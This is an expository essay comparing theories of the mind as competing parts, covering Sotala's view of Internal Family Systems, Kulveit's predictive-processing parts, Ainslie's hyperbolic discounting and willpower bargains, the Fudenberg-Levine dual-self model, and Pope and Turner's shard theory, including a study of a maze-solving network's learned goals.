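Sotala can also explain blending without little people. In *Subagents, introspective awareness, and blending* (2019), he contrasts a robot whose workspace contains "it's raining outside" with one whose workspace contains a report from sensor 62 that it is raining. The first robot takes the rain as a fact. In the second, another process can add what it knows about the sensor, such as that its readings are often wrong. Similarly, an angry person who is fully blended takes it as a fact that her friend is horrible. If she is partly blended, she suspects that she is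 being unfair but snaps at the friend anyway. Once unblended, she notices the thought that her friend is horrible and can consider whether it is right.

The Self then becomes a condition of the whole system, in which no part has a disproportionate share of the votes. This removes the most mysterious element of IFS, but it doesn't explain why a mind without alarms should be calm, curious and compassionate. Sotala cites the psychologist Barbara Fredrickson's suggestion that positive emotions lead us to play, explore and enjoy company, which builds skills and friendships for later. A creature that is safe for the moment is free to do these things. This explains curiosity quite well, but compassion less convincingly.

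### How literally Sotala takes parts

When someone later asked how literally he takes the IFS model of parts, Sotala (2022) answered in *My current take on Internal Family Systems “parts”* that parts are more than a metaphor but less literal than IFS books suggest. He thinks the brain really contains subroutines "doing their own thing". He describes them as clusters of beliefs, emotions and values that become active at different times, under a mix of innate and learned rules. He thinks people can deal with these clusters by treating them as if they were minds.

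Sotala's example is an IFS case study of a client with a "confuser", a part that muddles her thinking whenever she approaches an unpleasant subject. He supposes that some brain processes mark certain states as uncomfortable and that others are wired to escape them, but he does not believe that anything in her brain is trying to confuse her. On his account, something once happened to confuse her while she was uncomfortable, and the confusion pushed the discomfort out of her workspace. A learning process registered the relief and brought the confusion back the next time she felt that way.

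When the therapist asks her to talk to the confuser, she brings into the workspace a learned prediction that confusion will make her feel better. Other processes can then compare this prediction with their own information. If that information includes better ways to cope, the rule that triggers the confusion may change. Sotala says he doesn't fully understand this step, and the whole account of why the therapy works depends on it.

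Sotala also partly defends the idea of "child parts". If she first learned the trick at six, her brain may have stored a snapshot of its state at the time, including her other feelings and ways of thinking. In that limited sense, she is talking to a six-year-old when she talks to the confuser. He also thinks the method works better if she treats the part as an actual child. If she receives compassion while recalling being lonely, she adds the experience of someone caring to a memory of nobody caring, and this may change the rule she drew from it. So he expects talking to parts to help whether or not they are sentient, which means he cannot use its success as evidence that they are.

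The confuser may not need to be a part. The story involves one learning process and one kind of reward, relief from discomfort, and a single learner could pick up many such tricks. They would then be habits, with no values of their own to compete over. Sotala's summary of the idea for the Alignment Forum allows a similar view, in which subagents are passive sets of beliefs that the same system uses one at a time.

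A plainer description might also be shorter. Suppose the student has learned to fear ten kinds of situation and knows four ways of escaping. A separate part for each combination would make forty parts, while a list of the fears and strategies would cover the same behaviour in fourteen entries. The longer description would be useful if the combinations behaved independently, so that therapy on one did not change the others, or if they competed in ways we could not predict from the list.

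The test for agency, whether a blocked part finds another way to reach its goal, also applies to the confuser. Suppose the therapist keeps the client on the subject, and the client immediately makes a joke, then gets a headache, then remembers an appointment. That would look less like a single learned rule, though the same discomfort might just trigger several old habits.

### Parts as predictions that the brain will not give up

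In *Multi-agent predictive minds and AI alignment* (2018), Jan Kulveit argues that most theories make the parts of the mind too complex or too simple. He says psychologists tend to describe parts as almost complete people, while many of Minsky's agents are hardly more complicated than a logic gate. He looks for something in between, starting from *predictive processing*, a theory in which the brain constantly predicts its sensory input at many levels, from patches of light up to people and situations.

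*Prediction error* is the difference between what the brain predicted and the signal it received. If the brain predicts a body temperature of 37.0 degrees and the signal indicates 36.6, the error is 0.4 degrees. Unlike the error in reinforcement learning, which concerns only reward, this error can concern anything the brain predicts. The whole system works to reduce it.

The brain can reduce a prediction error in two ways. It can revise the prediction, as when you realise that the man across the street is a coat on a hook. Or it can act to make the prediction come true, which theorists call *active inference*. If a cold person's brain keeps predicting a body temperature of 37 degrees, the error will persist until she warms up by shivering or putting on a jumper.

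Kulveit's parts are predictions of this stubborn kind. Evolution has given the brain certain expectations, such as not being hungry, that evidence doesn't change. A subprogram tracks the relevant quantity, "predicts" the desirable level and signals an error when the actual level differs, which creates a need to act. Some of these quantities are simple, but others, such as social status, take a lot of computation to track. The student might have one subprogram that predicts her friends will include her and another that predicts she will be good at her subject. She can't satisfy both on Wednesday evening, so either choice leaves an error.

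These subprograms sit deep inside the hierarchy and have no direct contact with the world. They respond to abstract quantities that other layers compute, so the one that tracks inclusion responds to an estimate of how included she is rather than directly to her friends. If Kulveit is right, scrolling through photos of last weekend might make it less active for a while.

He describes the parts as "agenty", but how strongly he means this varies. In the comments on his post he says that each part optimises a utility function, a single numerical scale for ranking outcomes, and that some can probably model the others and treat them as competitors. That comes close to the agency claim. In *Hierarchical Agency* (2024) he uses a weaker test from Dennett, by which something counts as an agent if we can usefully predict it by attributing beliefs and desires to it. A part could pass this test without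 planning anything, much as we can describe a thermostat's behaviour by saying that it wants the room at 20 degrees.

In this model, beliefs and motives are hard to separate because both are predictions, so someone who firmly expects to fail may act in ways that bring failure about. Kulveit also expects people to be fairly consistent when a decision involves only one part, and much less so when very different parts disagree. For example, most people trade shares for money sensibly enough, but the student might pay £15 for a taxi to save half an hour on Wednesday, then spend an hour going round the shops on Thursday to save £3. People do behave this way, but a single valuation could produce the same pattern if it were noisier for comparisons that people seldom make.

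Kulveit says he has no formal training in cognitive neuroscience. He gives a credence of 0.95 to predictive processing as a theory of perception, 0.6 to active inference as a basic design principle, and 0.8 to the hypothesis that connects the two with competing parts. He adds that a purist would probably call the parts competing predictions and see nothing new in them.

It is also unclear why a fixed prediction would lead to action. In an ordinary predictive network, each component learns to predict its own input. If one component keeps giving the same output regardless of the evidence, its neighbours should learn to ignore it. To have any influence, the fixed prediction must be compared with imagined plans as well as the present state, so that when the student imagines staying in all week, an error appears and she changes the plan. But a system that searches for the plan with the fewest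 such errors looks rather like a single planner that takes several needs into account, and the needs may be no more than inputs to a single valuation.

A commenter on Kulveit's post makes a broader objection to the several theories that extend predictive processing to action. At least one of them reproduces ordinary planning for the best expected outcome exactly, so it makes no distinctive predictions about behaviour. The commenter argues that the versions that do make distinctive predictions tend to predict that we prefer the familiar, whereas people and animals are often curious. The commenter cites a comparison by Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau of two theoretical agents, one that values surprise and one that avoids it. The agent that avoids surprise gathers a little information and then shuts out as much novelty as it can, which seems unlike human behaviour.

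The commenter also proposes an experiment in which an animal pushes an object towards a target while false feedback makes the object seem further back than it is. The feedback then suddenly becomes accurate. An animal that only wants the reward should continue from the object's real position, while one that is trying to make its predictions come true might first push the object back to where it had believed it was. But the commenter concedes that an animal that had learned a route to the target might also go back, because it trusts that route more than a new one.

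## Short-range and long-range interests that bargain over time

The psychiatrist George Ainslie divides the mind by how long rewards take to arrive, whereas Internal Family Systems divides it by what its parts protect and Kulveit's model by what they predict. In his books *Picoeconomics* (1992) and *Breakdown of Will* (2001), an *interest* is the behaviour that a reward at a given delay has trained. Evenings out have trained the student to check her phone and to sit where her friends will find her. Good marks, which arrive much later, have trained her to draw up timetables and go to the library early. Ainslie thinks that interests like these compete because a reward's present value depends on its delay in a way that makes different interests stronger at different times.

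### How a preference reverses

Ainslie's theory uses the *hyperbolic discounting* formula, V = A/(1 + kD), where V is the value a person places on a reward now, A is its value when it arrives, D is the delay, and k measures the person's impatience.

Suppose the student's k is 0.5, with delays in days. An evening out on Wednesday is worth 50 to her when it starts. If she stays in to study, she gets a carefree weekend after a good exam, worth 100 when it arrives three days later. On the previous Friday, five days before the evening out, the evening is worth 50/3.5 = 14.3 to her and the weekend 100/5 = 20, so she sincerely plans to study. By Tuesday evening, both are worth 33.3. On Wednesday evening, going out is worth the full 50 and the weekend only 100/2.5 = 40, so she goes out. Between Friday and Wednesday she learns nothing new about the exam or her friends, and her k stays the same.

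Economists traditionally assumed *exponential* discounting, in which a reward loses the same proportion of its value with each day of delay. An exponential discounter who on Wednesday valued the weekend at 40 and the outing at 50 would have valued them at 8.7 and 10.9 on the previous Friday, and would have planned to go out all along.

A review of Ainslie's second book, *Breakdown of Will*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews discusses someone like the writer John Cheever, who plans in the morning to work in the evening but prefers a drink when the afternoon comes. Such a person eventually notices the pattern and has to find a way to get through the afternoon without drinking. The student could give her phone to a flatmate on Friday, while she still prefers to study. Willpower is harder to explain, because it has to work on Wednesday, when going out is worth more to her than studying.

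### Treating tonight as a precedent

Ainslie explains willpower as a repeated bargain in which a person reads each choice as a precedent for later ones. Suppose the student has four exams, ten days apart, and faces the same choice before each. If she expects to make all four choices the same way, she has to compare two whole series:

- Going out every time is worth 50 + 8.3 + 4.5 + 3.1 = 66.0.
- Studying every time is worth 40 + 13.3 + 8 + 5.7 = 67.0.

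Studying wins, although it loses when she considers tonight alone. The hyperbolic curve is steep at first and then flattens, so waiting three extra days matters much less when both rewards are at least ten days off. With only three exams, going out would still win by 62.9 to 61.3. Bundling the choices would never help an exponential discounter, because the outing would have the same proportional advantage in every pair.

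The student has a more attractive plan, worth 77.0: go out tonight and study before the other three exams. Ainslie accepts that such a plan always wins if the person can believe in it, so the theory has to explain what stops her from believing it. He argues that going out tonight would give her evidence that she will go out next time too. He compares her position to a repeated prisoner's dilemma between the student tonight and the student on later evenings. In this game, each player gains by cheating once, but both lose if cheating becomes the norm.

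Considering tonight alone, staying in is worth 10 less to her than going out, while studying before the other three exams is worth 11.0 more to her than going out before them. Staying in is therefore worthwhile only if she believes it raises her chance of studying later by about 91 percentage points. With ten exams in the series, about 51 points would be enough. If Ainslie is right, people should find it easier to resist a temptation they expect to face often, such as a daily cigarette, than one they expect to face only a few times.

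A person can also renegotiate the bargain. A smoker can allow herself a cigarette on her birthday without much damage, because birthdays are rare and easy to identify. An exception for hard weeks is more dangerous, because it is easier to stretch. Ainslie thinks this is why people like clear boundaries. The student would probably do better with "no evenings out in exam week" than with "not too many".

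Precedents can also do harm. In one of Ainslie's examples, a student tries to speak up in class and loses her nerve. If she reads this as evidence about her courage in general, each further attempt puts more of her confidence at risk, and she may protect what is left by deciding that she just can't talk in class. Jeanne Peijnenburg argues in *Shaping your past selves* that a present action can shape past behaviour as well as set a precedent. For instance, if the student stays in tonight, last week's evening at her desk becomes the start of a habit, but if she goes out, it becomes a fluke.

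Relapse provides some of the best everyday evidence that people treat their choices as precedents. Researchers studying drinkers, smokers and dieters have found that a single lapse after a period of success often causes people to suddenly lose confidence that they can resist the next temptation. Ainslie also cites experiments in which the harm came from recovering alcoholics' belief that they had drunk alcohol. That fits his account well, though someone might also lose confidence after a lapse because she has learned that the temptation is stronger than she thought.

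### Experiments on bundling

Ainslie and John Monterosso used eight rats to test whether discounted rewards add up. Each rat chose between a small amount of sugar water at once and a larger amount after three seconds. In one condition a single choice produced the same reward three times in succession, and in the other the rat chose again each time. All eight were more willing to wait when one choice determined all three rewards. The rats presumably did not see their choices as precedents, so the experiment supports the adding up of discounted rewards but does not show whether precedents matter.

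Two studies of people, one by Kris Kirby and Barbarose Guastello and one by Andre Hofmeyr and colleagues, came closer to Ainslie's bargain. In the free condition, people made a series of separate choices, some time apart, between smaller, sooner and larger, later rewards. The suggested condition was the same, except that the experimenters pointed out at the start that people's first choice would probably predict their later ones. In the forced condition, the first choice settled the whole series. According to *Behavioral trainings and manipulations to reduce delay discounting*, a 2019 systematic review, people in both studies were more patient in the suggested condition than in the free one, and most patient in the forced one.

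The suggested condition matters most for Ainslie, because its participants remained free to take the smaller reward now and the larger ones later. The evidence from this condition is modest. The smokers in Hofmeyr's study became significantly more patient about money, but Kirby and Guastello found a significant effect only for food. Ainslie himself says the results with short series and small rewards have not been dramatic.

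The largest test of the arithmetic is by Stein and Madden (2021), in *Choice bundling, unpacked*. They asked 252 adults, recruited online, to choose between a hypothetical $500 starting now and $1,000 starting later, each paid in one, three or nine instalments. In earlier experiments, bundled rewards had added up to more money, and people are known to be more patient about larger sums, so Stein and Madden kept the totals fixed. They then adjusted the delay until each person found the two options about equally good.

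| Instalments | Average delay at which the options were equal | Delay the hyperbolic formula gives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 266 days | (starting point) |
| 3 | 443 days | about 410 days |
| 9 | 715 days | about 650 days |

The observed and predicted results appeared to agree closely, and the difference between them was not statistically significant, but individuals varied so much that Stein and Madden could not establish that the two were equivalent. The choices were also hypothetical and binding, so nobody had to keep a resolution. *Choice Bundling Increases Valuation of Delayed Losses More Than Gains* reports a larger effect for losses in cigarette smokers, which could be useful in treatment because much of what smokers stand to lose is far off.

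The psychologists Uzma Khan and Ravi Dhar reported nearly the opposite of Ainslie's prediction. They argued that people who see a choice as one of a series exercise less self-control, because they expect to behave better next time. In the example above, that is the plan worth 77.0. So thinking about later choices produces willpower only if the person takes tonight's choice as a sign of what she will do later. Ainslie's theory doesn't predict who will take it that way and who will give in tonight and plan to do better later.

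### Planners, doers and the cost of self-control

Some economists assign long-range and short-range motives to different selves. Richard Thaler and Hersh Shefrin proposed in 1981 that a person consists of a farsighted *planner* and a series of *doers*, each of whom lives for one period and cares only about it. The planner can make a doer feel guilty about spending, or can set rules that leave the doer less to spend. This explains why people join savings schemes that lock their money away, even when the schemes pay little interest. An ordinary rational saver would have no reason to want this restriction.

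Thaler and Shefrin's model covers only saving. *A Dual Self Model of Impulse Control* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2004; published 2006) extended the idea to other choices. Its long-run self and short-run selves have the same preferences about the present, but only the long-run self cares about the future. In each period, the long-run self first chooses how much self-control to use. Self-control changes what the short-run self wants, but makes the present less enjoyable for both. The short-run self then does whatever it now likes best.

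The cost depends on how tempting the best forgone option is. In the simplest version it is

C = γ(M − u),

where M is tonight's enjoyment from the most tempting option, u is tonight's enjoyment from the option she actually takes, and γ is how hard self-control is for her. Suppose going out offers the student 6 tonight, studying offers 1, and γ is 0.4. Studying then has a self-control cost of 0.4 × (6 − 1) = 2, on top of the 5 she gives up by missing the outing. She will study only if the later benefits are worth more than 7 to her now.

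This model accounts for preference reversals without a hyperbolic curve. On Friday, neither Wednesday's outing nor the weekend affects the short-run self, so planning to study takes no self-control. For the same reason, the model predicts that people will restrict their future options. It also predicts that they will put off unpleasant tasks when self-control takes effort.

Fudenberg and Levine also apply the model to a puzzle about gambling. The economist Matthew Rabin showed that, on standard assumptions, someone who would always refuse an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110 must also refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any sum at all, which is absurd. In the dual-self model, people judge small gambles by the immediate pleasure at stake because they spend small winnings straight away, but they judge large gambles by the effect on the rest of their lives because they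 save most of a large win.

Another prediction comes from *convex* costs, which means that each extra unit of self-control is harder to exert than the last. If remembering a long number uses the same capacity as self-control, convex costs predict that it will make dessert harder to resist. Experiments have found that people do give in to dessert more often while they are trying to keep a long number in mind.

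Convex costs also imply that an option the student rejects can change which of the others she picks. Suppose the cost is 0.1 × (M − u)². The table gives each option's worth tonight and its total worth to the long-run self, before and after subtracting that cost.

| Option | Tonight | Total before cost | Net worth without the party | Net worth with the party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study | 1 | 12 | 11.1 | 5.6 |
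| An hour at a café | 4 | 9.5 | 9.5 | 7.0 |
| Party | 9 | 6 | not available | 6.0 |

She studies when there is no party, but when there is one, she turns it down and goes to the café. People seem to settle for a smaller indulgence in this way. With the simpler cost formula, a party would add the same amount to the cost of studying and of going to the café, so it could not reverse their ranking.

Fudenberg and Levine (2012) revised the model in *Timing and Self-Control* because they found that when the short-run self cares only about the current period, the predictions depend too heavily on how the modeller divides up time. A short-run self that lives for an hour behaves quite differently from one that lives for a day. In the revised model, the short-run self cares somewhat about the future, and recent self-control depletes a mental resource. In their *Risk, Delay, and Convex Self-Control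 Costs*, a horizon of one day fits most of the data.

Ainslie objects to giving will its own supply of motivation. He points out that expecting a tiring task reduces self-control as much as doing one, which is hard to explain if a resource has run out. Exerting self-control may not even reduce it afterward. Martin Hagger and colleagues repeated a standard experiment across many laboratories in 2016 and found almost no effect. This is a problem for the 2012 model's resource, but not for the 2006 cost formula.

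The two theories also differ in how definite their predictions are. Fudenberg and Levine consider it an advantage that their model usually gives a single answer. Ainslie says in *“Eyes open” self-control* that his theory cannot predict a unique preference from the incentives alone. The student may stay in because she trusts herself to keep staying in, or go out because she doesn't, and either expectation can be self-fulfilling. This may well be realistic, but it makes the theory harder to refute.

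The experiments with binding bundles do not distinguish the bargaining model from the dual-self model. If one choice settles four evenings, the student exerts self-control once and benefits four times, so the dual-self model should predict more patience too. The suggested condition is more informative, because telling people that their first choice predicts later ones changes neither their rewards nor the immediate temptation.

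### One person at different times

One objection is that none of this requires parts. The same student wanted to study on Friday and wanted to go out on Wednesday, and people often change their minds.

Ainslie accepts much of this. In his paper on self-control, he says that the bargaining he describes requires neither a separate faculty of will nor brain centres with incompatible goals. He argues for interests by pointing out that ordinary changes of mind involve no struggle. Someone who stops liking curry has no reason to hide the takeaway menu from herself. The student, however, can foresee on Friday what she will want on Wednesday and take steps against it, and on Wednesday she can look for a loophole in Friday's resolution. In *A Selectionist Model of the Ego*, Ainslie (2003) starts from the point that every discount curve except the exponential sometimes predicts reversals of preference.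 If so, rewards at different delays will keep training both sorts of behaviour, and neither will eliminate the other.

This is a good defence of the descriptive claim because it explains why the student's two sides keep returning and when each will be ahead. It gives the mechanism claim much less support, because one formula with one value of k produced the whole conflict. It also places most of the conflict between moments rather than within one, as the Stoics did when they said that one mind turns back and forth. Some opposition remains on Wednesday evening, because going out wins by 50 to 40 if she considers tonight alone and loses by 66.0 to 67.0 if she considers the series. But one valuation could produce both results, applied once to the single evening and once to the series.

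The dual-self model also works with a single self. Fudenberg and Levine prove that, under their assumptions, the game between the selves produces the same behaviour as a single decision-maker who subtracts a penalty for self-control from the value of each option. They say the model can equally well describe one self with two subsystems. They prefer two selves partly because early brain-imaging work seemed to find separate areas for impulsive and planned choices. No record of the student's choices could show which description is right.

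### The evidence for hyperbolic discounting

Ainslie (2005), in *A bazaar of opinions mostly fit within picoeconomics*, called the evidence for hyperbolic discounting "overwhelming". Experimenters have found hyperbolic discount curves in pigeons, rats, children and adults, with rewards ranging from food to money. Stein and Madden note that the simple hyperbolic formula tends to explain the most variation in people's choices with the fewest adjustable parameters.

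The economists Glenn Harrison and Morten Lau suggested in 2005 that the human results could be an artefact. A participant offered $50 today or $100 next month may choose the $50 because she doubts that the experimenter will send the $100. One remedy is to delay both payments, so that both depend on the same promise. Harrison and Lau held that people discount exponentially in experiments with proper controls and real money. Ainslie cites other experiments in which people still overvalued the earlier of two delayed rewards. Doubts about payment also cannot explain the results from pigeons.

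When researchers more recently fitted curves to individual adults' choices about money, exponential curves fit better than hyperbolic ones for about half of the adults. Ainslie replies that these adults presumably discounted hyperbolically as children and learned to compensate, for example by using personal rules. This is possible, but it weakens the theory's predictions about adults, because both kinds of curve now seem compatible with it. Researchers could test his reply by following children as they grow up and checking whether those who become consistent about money still reverse their preferences about things for which they have no rules.

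Ross (2021), in *Is resolve mainly about resisting hyperbolic discounting?*, makes a different complaint, that Ainslie gives too much weight to delay. Ross's reasons are that animals seldom face choices that differ only in when they can consume something, and that outside the laboratory delay usually adds uncertainty. The student may go out partly because she can't be sure that another evening's reading will improve her mark. Some of what looks like impatience would then be a reasonable response to risk, and she would need better information more than willpower.

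Other theorists trace impulsiveness to *visceral* states such as hunger, anger and sexual arousal. Arousal makes people less patient, even about money. Ainslie thinks such states cannot fully explain impulsiveness, because people also procrastinate when calm and reverse their preferences between rewards that are months away. Reversals at those delays are also hard to explain with a model whose short-run self has a horizon of one day.

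A reversal does not require a hyperbolic curve. Suppose 70% of the student's valuation comes from a process that halves a reward's value for each day of delay, and 30% from one that ignores delay. On Wednesday, the weekend is then worth 38.8 to her and going out is worth 50. Five days earlier, the weekend was worth 30.3 and going out 16.1. Each process is consistent over time, because the first always favours going out and the second always favours the weekend. The reversal appears only when the student's brain adds their valuations together.

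## Learned circuits that keep themselves in use

In Ainslie's theory, interests are behaviours trained by rewards at different delays. Shard theory also traces a mind's parts to past rewards, but divides them by the situations in which the rewards came. Quintin Pope, a doctoral student at Oregon State University, and Alex Turner, then at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, proposed it in *The shard theory of human values* (2022). Both work on AI safety and wanted to know how any learning system, human or artificial, comes to value things.

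A *shard* is a learned influence on decisions, active in situations like those in which it led to reward. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a short summary of the essay, uses friendship as an example. Someone sees a friend smile, and her brain registers this as a reward. Learning then strengthens the thoughts that came just before, such as deciding to meet the friend or tell a joke. After many such moments, she has a friendship shard. If the student with the exam has one, the message about nine o'clock activates it.

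### From a taste of juice to a plan

Pope and Turner's main example is a baby who comes to value juice. They assume that genes supply fairly crude reward circuits, such as one that responds to sugar on the tongue, and that the baby learns most of the rest. Genes could not directly make her like juice pouches, because a newborn has no concept of a juice pouch and nothing fixes in advance which neurons will represent it.

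At first the baby waves her arms, happens to get a pouch to her mouth and tastes sugar. The taste sets off a reward signal. *Credit assignment*, the process that selects which recent brain activity to strengthen, then strengthens the movements and thoughts that came just before. Since the pouch was in front of her, the change has most effect when a pouch is in front of her again. At this stage she has little more than a habit of grabbing.

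Her brain also learns to predict what she will see, hear and feel next, whether or not a reward follows. These predictions build up into a *world model*, which lets her expect the pouch behind her to be there when she turns round. If turning round gets her juice, credit assignment strengthens that behaviour too, and later it strengthens thinking about where a pouch might be. Pope and Turner use the term *juice shard* for all the influences that juice has trained, taken together.

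Once the baby can imagine the results of an action, the shard also affects which plans she carries out. When the juice shard is active, it makes her more likely to carry out plans like those that have led to juice before, which Pope and Turner call *bidding*. Suppose the baby can crawl to the kitchen, where the juice is, or to her mother in the hall. If she has just seen the pouch go past, her juice shard bids 4 for the kitchen and another shard bids 3 for her mother, so she heads for the kitchen. If she hasn't seen it, the juice shard is inactive and she goes to her mother, though she likes juice as much as before.

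Shard theory gives a clear account of how separate influences might form, but the baby would behave the same way if it had a single valuation that gave more weight to juice when a pouch is in view.

The baby ends up wanting juice, an object in her world model, rather than the reward signal that trained her. In an interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, Pope called reward "the chisel that shapes those values". He added that people would not want brain surgery that falsely convinced them that everything was going well, even though it would make the brain's internal score very high.

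### Why people hide biscuits from themselves

Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, asked Pope about people who keep Oreos out of reach because they know they would eat them. Pope answered that this makes sense if seeing the packet activates a shard that is inactive while a person writes her shopping list. The influences active earlier can then prevail by keeping the packet out of view. Hiding the packet would make no sense for someone who assigns fixed values to eating an Oreo and to being fit, because she would weigh one against the other, and hiding it would only deprive her of information.

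Ainslie's discount curves also explain why people hide temptations. To tell his explanation apart from shard theory's, an experimenter has to change what people can see while keeping the delay the same. Walter Mischel and Ebbe Ebbesen did this in 1970 with nursery-school children, who could have one treat whenever they liked or wait for another that they preferred. The children waited about eleven minutes on average when both treats were out of sight, but only about one minute when both were in front of them. Shard theory explains this difference and discounting by delay does not, but theories that trace impulsiveness to states like hunger explain it too, because seeing food can make people hungry.

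### How much the genes can specify

Pope and Turner argued that genes cannot wire in a fear of death, because they have no way to locate the concept of death in a brain that has yet to learn it. The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller thought this revived the idea of the mind as a blank slate. He replied that genes don't need to locate anything, because different genes build slightly different animals, and the ones that work better leave more offspring. If genes had to locate a finished structure to shape it, he said, no spine or retina could have evolved either.

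Turner agreed that evolution had favoured people who avoid death. His claim about development was that genes cannot specify a circuit that fires if and only if someone is thinking about death, but can set up a learning process that usually produces a fear of death. Babies, for example, blink from birth but show no fear of death in the abstract. By the end of the exchange, Turner thought that he and Miller broadly agreed.

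Another difficulty is that twin studies find genetic influence on political attitudes and many other traits that no simple reward circuit could detect. Pope told AXRP that his starting guess for any trait is half genes and half environment. He thinks genes work mostly through reward, so that people whose reward circuits respond strongly to sugar are more likely to learn to love ice cream. When Filan asked about religious behaviour, Pope suggested that genes might make awe more rewarding for some people than for others. That is possible, but almost any heritable trait could be explained this way, since most traits go along with some feeling or bodily state.

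Pope also described an experiment that fits the juice story badly. Experimenters sprayed extremely salty water into rats' mouths, and the rats learned to avoid the sprayer. When the experimenters then injected them with a compound that mimics severe salt deprivation, the rats immediately went to the sprayer and tried to get salt water out of it, although their every experience with it had been unpleasant.

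Pope takes his explanation from Steven Byrnes, a researcher who writes about the brain and AI safety. An inborn predictor learns which things go with a salty taste, and an inborn rule makes those things attractive when the rat's body is short of salt. This seems a good explanation. It also means that a thing's value to the rat can reverse immediately, without any reward to train the change, so past rewards cannot be the only source of the rat's motives.

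### Deliberate thought

*shard theory is it true for humans* (2024) compares shard theory with what psychologists and neuroscientists know about learning. It finds that the theory's emphasis on context fits conditioning well, but that conditioning is only one kind of learning. For example, a person may reach for a juice box out of habit, then stop because it belongs to a colleague who would be upset. She probably never learned this from a reward for leaving juice alone. People take most of the ideas behind their long-term plans from what others say and do. Brain structure also affects what people value, since a dog with the same experiences as a child would come to value quite different things.

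Pope answered the first point by saying that a situation can include a person's own thoughts. If she notices that she is thinking rudely about someone, a shard might become active and push her thoughts in a kinder direction. Filan offered himself as a counterexample to the idea that abstract thought seldom affects food choices. He is a vegan who rules out dishes on a menu on principle, even though he thinks meat is tasty. Pope said Filan was unusual, then suggested that people learn a preference for consistency in their moral beliefs, which can extend their concern from humans to fish.

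This helps with the vegan example but makes the theory vaguer. If any thought can count as a situation, and any change in later thoughts can count as an influence, then "shard" covers nearly everything a person has learned to do.

### Old ideas under a new name

Several readers thought shard theory was mostly familiar. Kulveit said shards were basically the same as the parts in his own predictive-processing model. One difference is that evolution sets the fixed predictions in Kulveit's model, while experience creates shards. Another reader called shard theory mostly an attractive name for Byrnes's picture of the brain, with some suggestive language about agents. Turner agreed that the theory owed an enormous amount to Byrnes and said he knew of no disagreement between them about neuroscience. He thought its new contribution was the emphasis on how learned influences compete, reach agreements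 and take part in moral reflection.

Turner also denied that shards are agents. He and Pope had written that shards have no world models of their own, and that most are optimisers only to the extent that a bacterium or a thermostat is. So a shard could not be an agent like Sabby, the snake who could turn down a bargain.

The complaint about vagueness is harder to answer. An otherwise enthusiastic reader asked how many neurons make up a shard, whether that number changes, and whether neurons can move from one shard to another. When Filan asked whether the same shard can both suggest plans and judge them, Pope said that taking a view would go beyond the evidence.

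Turner insisted that the theory does rule things out. People in obedience experiments follow cruel orders from an authoritative man in a lab coat, which makes sense if they have often been rewarded for deferring to people like him. The theory would be wrong if ordinary people became especially deferential around chihuahuas. But any theory in which people learn from rewards would make the same prediction.

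Turner later said that he had burned out before getting past introductory material. He blamed this partly on people telling him that everyone already knew the theory, often without seeming to understand it themselves. He had also not confirmed some of his basic suspicions about what real learning systems develop.

### A network in a maze

In 2023 Turner and several colleagues looked for shards in a small artificial network that other researchers had trained to find cheese in randomly generated mazes. During training, those researchers always placed the cheese in or near the top right corner. When they moved it elsewhere, the network often went to the top right anyway. Pope described the result on AXRP as two influences that depend on context, with the network going to the cheese when cheese is nearby and otherwise to the top right of the region it is in.

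The fuller paper that Ulisse Mini, Turner and colleagues released later that year supports part of this description. They found eleven channels in the network that tracked the position of the cheese, and they could partly redirect the network to a square of their choice by editing the activity in these channels. But the representation of the cheese was redundant and spread out, and their control was incomplete. They had good evidence that one trained network pursued different goals in different situations, but much less evidence that it contained two separate parts competing with each other.

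Turner and others soon adapted the editing technique to change the output of language models. That work tested how well people can steer a network, not whether its goals are parts. The maze study provides no direct evidence about human brains, and its network showed no sign of steering itself into situations that would keep either influence in use.

### The argument from pruning

Pope had suggested in April 2022, some months before the essay on shards, that human brain circuits do something like this. The brain slowly prunes circuits it doesn't use, so he argued that a circuit should last longer if it influences a person's actions in ways that keep it in use. Such a circuit is a *self-preserving circuit*. Pope concluded that most of the circuits a brain retains, including the ones that implement its values, have something like an instinct for self-preservation.

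For example, whenever the student's circuit for enjoying company is active on a Wednesday, it might also lead her to agree to come the following week. The next message then activates the circuit again. A circuit for enjoying chess that never led her to arrange another game would be active less often.

Pope thought this could explain why people acquire most of their values in childhood. Each value governs a range of decisions, and circuits that already govern a range resist being replaced, so fewer decisions are left for new values to govern as a person gets older. He used the same idea to explain why people refuse *wireheading*, the direct stimulation of the brain's reward system, and how a rule such as "don't steal" survives when a person who holds it becomes interested in utilitarianism.

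*broad picture of human values* describes a different way for shards to preserve themselves, which depends on foresight. When a person chooses between imagined futures, her shards count against those in which she no longer cares about what she cares about now. Few people would agree to become someone who hates their family, because their family would suffer. A shard that is repeatedly outweighed by others, such as a liking for lollipops in someone who worries about dentists, eventually fades.

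Pope's route requires no foresight, and the two routes can lead to different behaviour. If the student refuses a pill that would make her indifferent to her friends, she may simply care about them, and any protection for the circuit is a side effect. But if she could move abroad and her friends would be just as happy without her, concern for them would give her no reason to stay. A self-preserving circuit would still make her reluctant to leave, though so would enjoying their company.

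### Parts as regions of a distribution

One reader asked Pope how agent-like he thought these circuits were, and whether they could reason about means and ends. Pope replied that treating the circuits as separate was a simplification. Only a small fraction of the brain's neurons respond to any given input, and the active set and its connections change every time. He described the brain as a probability distribution over possible circuits, from which it draws a new configuration for each situation. In his account, the apparent parts are dense regions of this distribution, or groups of similar configurations that the brain assembles often. A simple configuration can also recruit more capable ones when a plan is needed, much as a firm hires consultants.

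On this view, many overlapping sets of neurons in the student favour going out, rather than one fixed set, and she uses a slightly different one each Wednesday. A 2017 study by Laura Driscoll and colleagues is compatible with this. They recorded from the parietal cortex of mice running through a virtual maze. Over several weeks, many neurons changed which part of the task they responded to, while the mice continued to perform it well.

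Pope later used an imaginary three-layer network to show how parts with different values could arise inside one learner. Training rewards the network for manipulating people, solving maths problems and helping people. Each layer specialises in one task, and credit assignment is perfect, so a reward for a task changes only the layer that handles it. The helping layer never learns from maths rewards, so it cannot come to value maths. One can describe the network as one agent with three layers or as three agents that pass messages, and the training is identical either way. Pope prefers the second description because the layers have learned to value different things.

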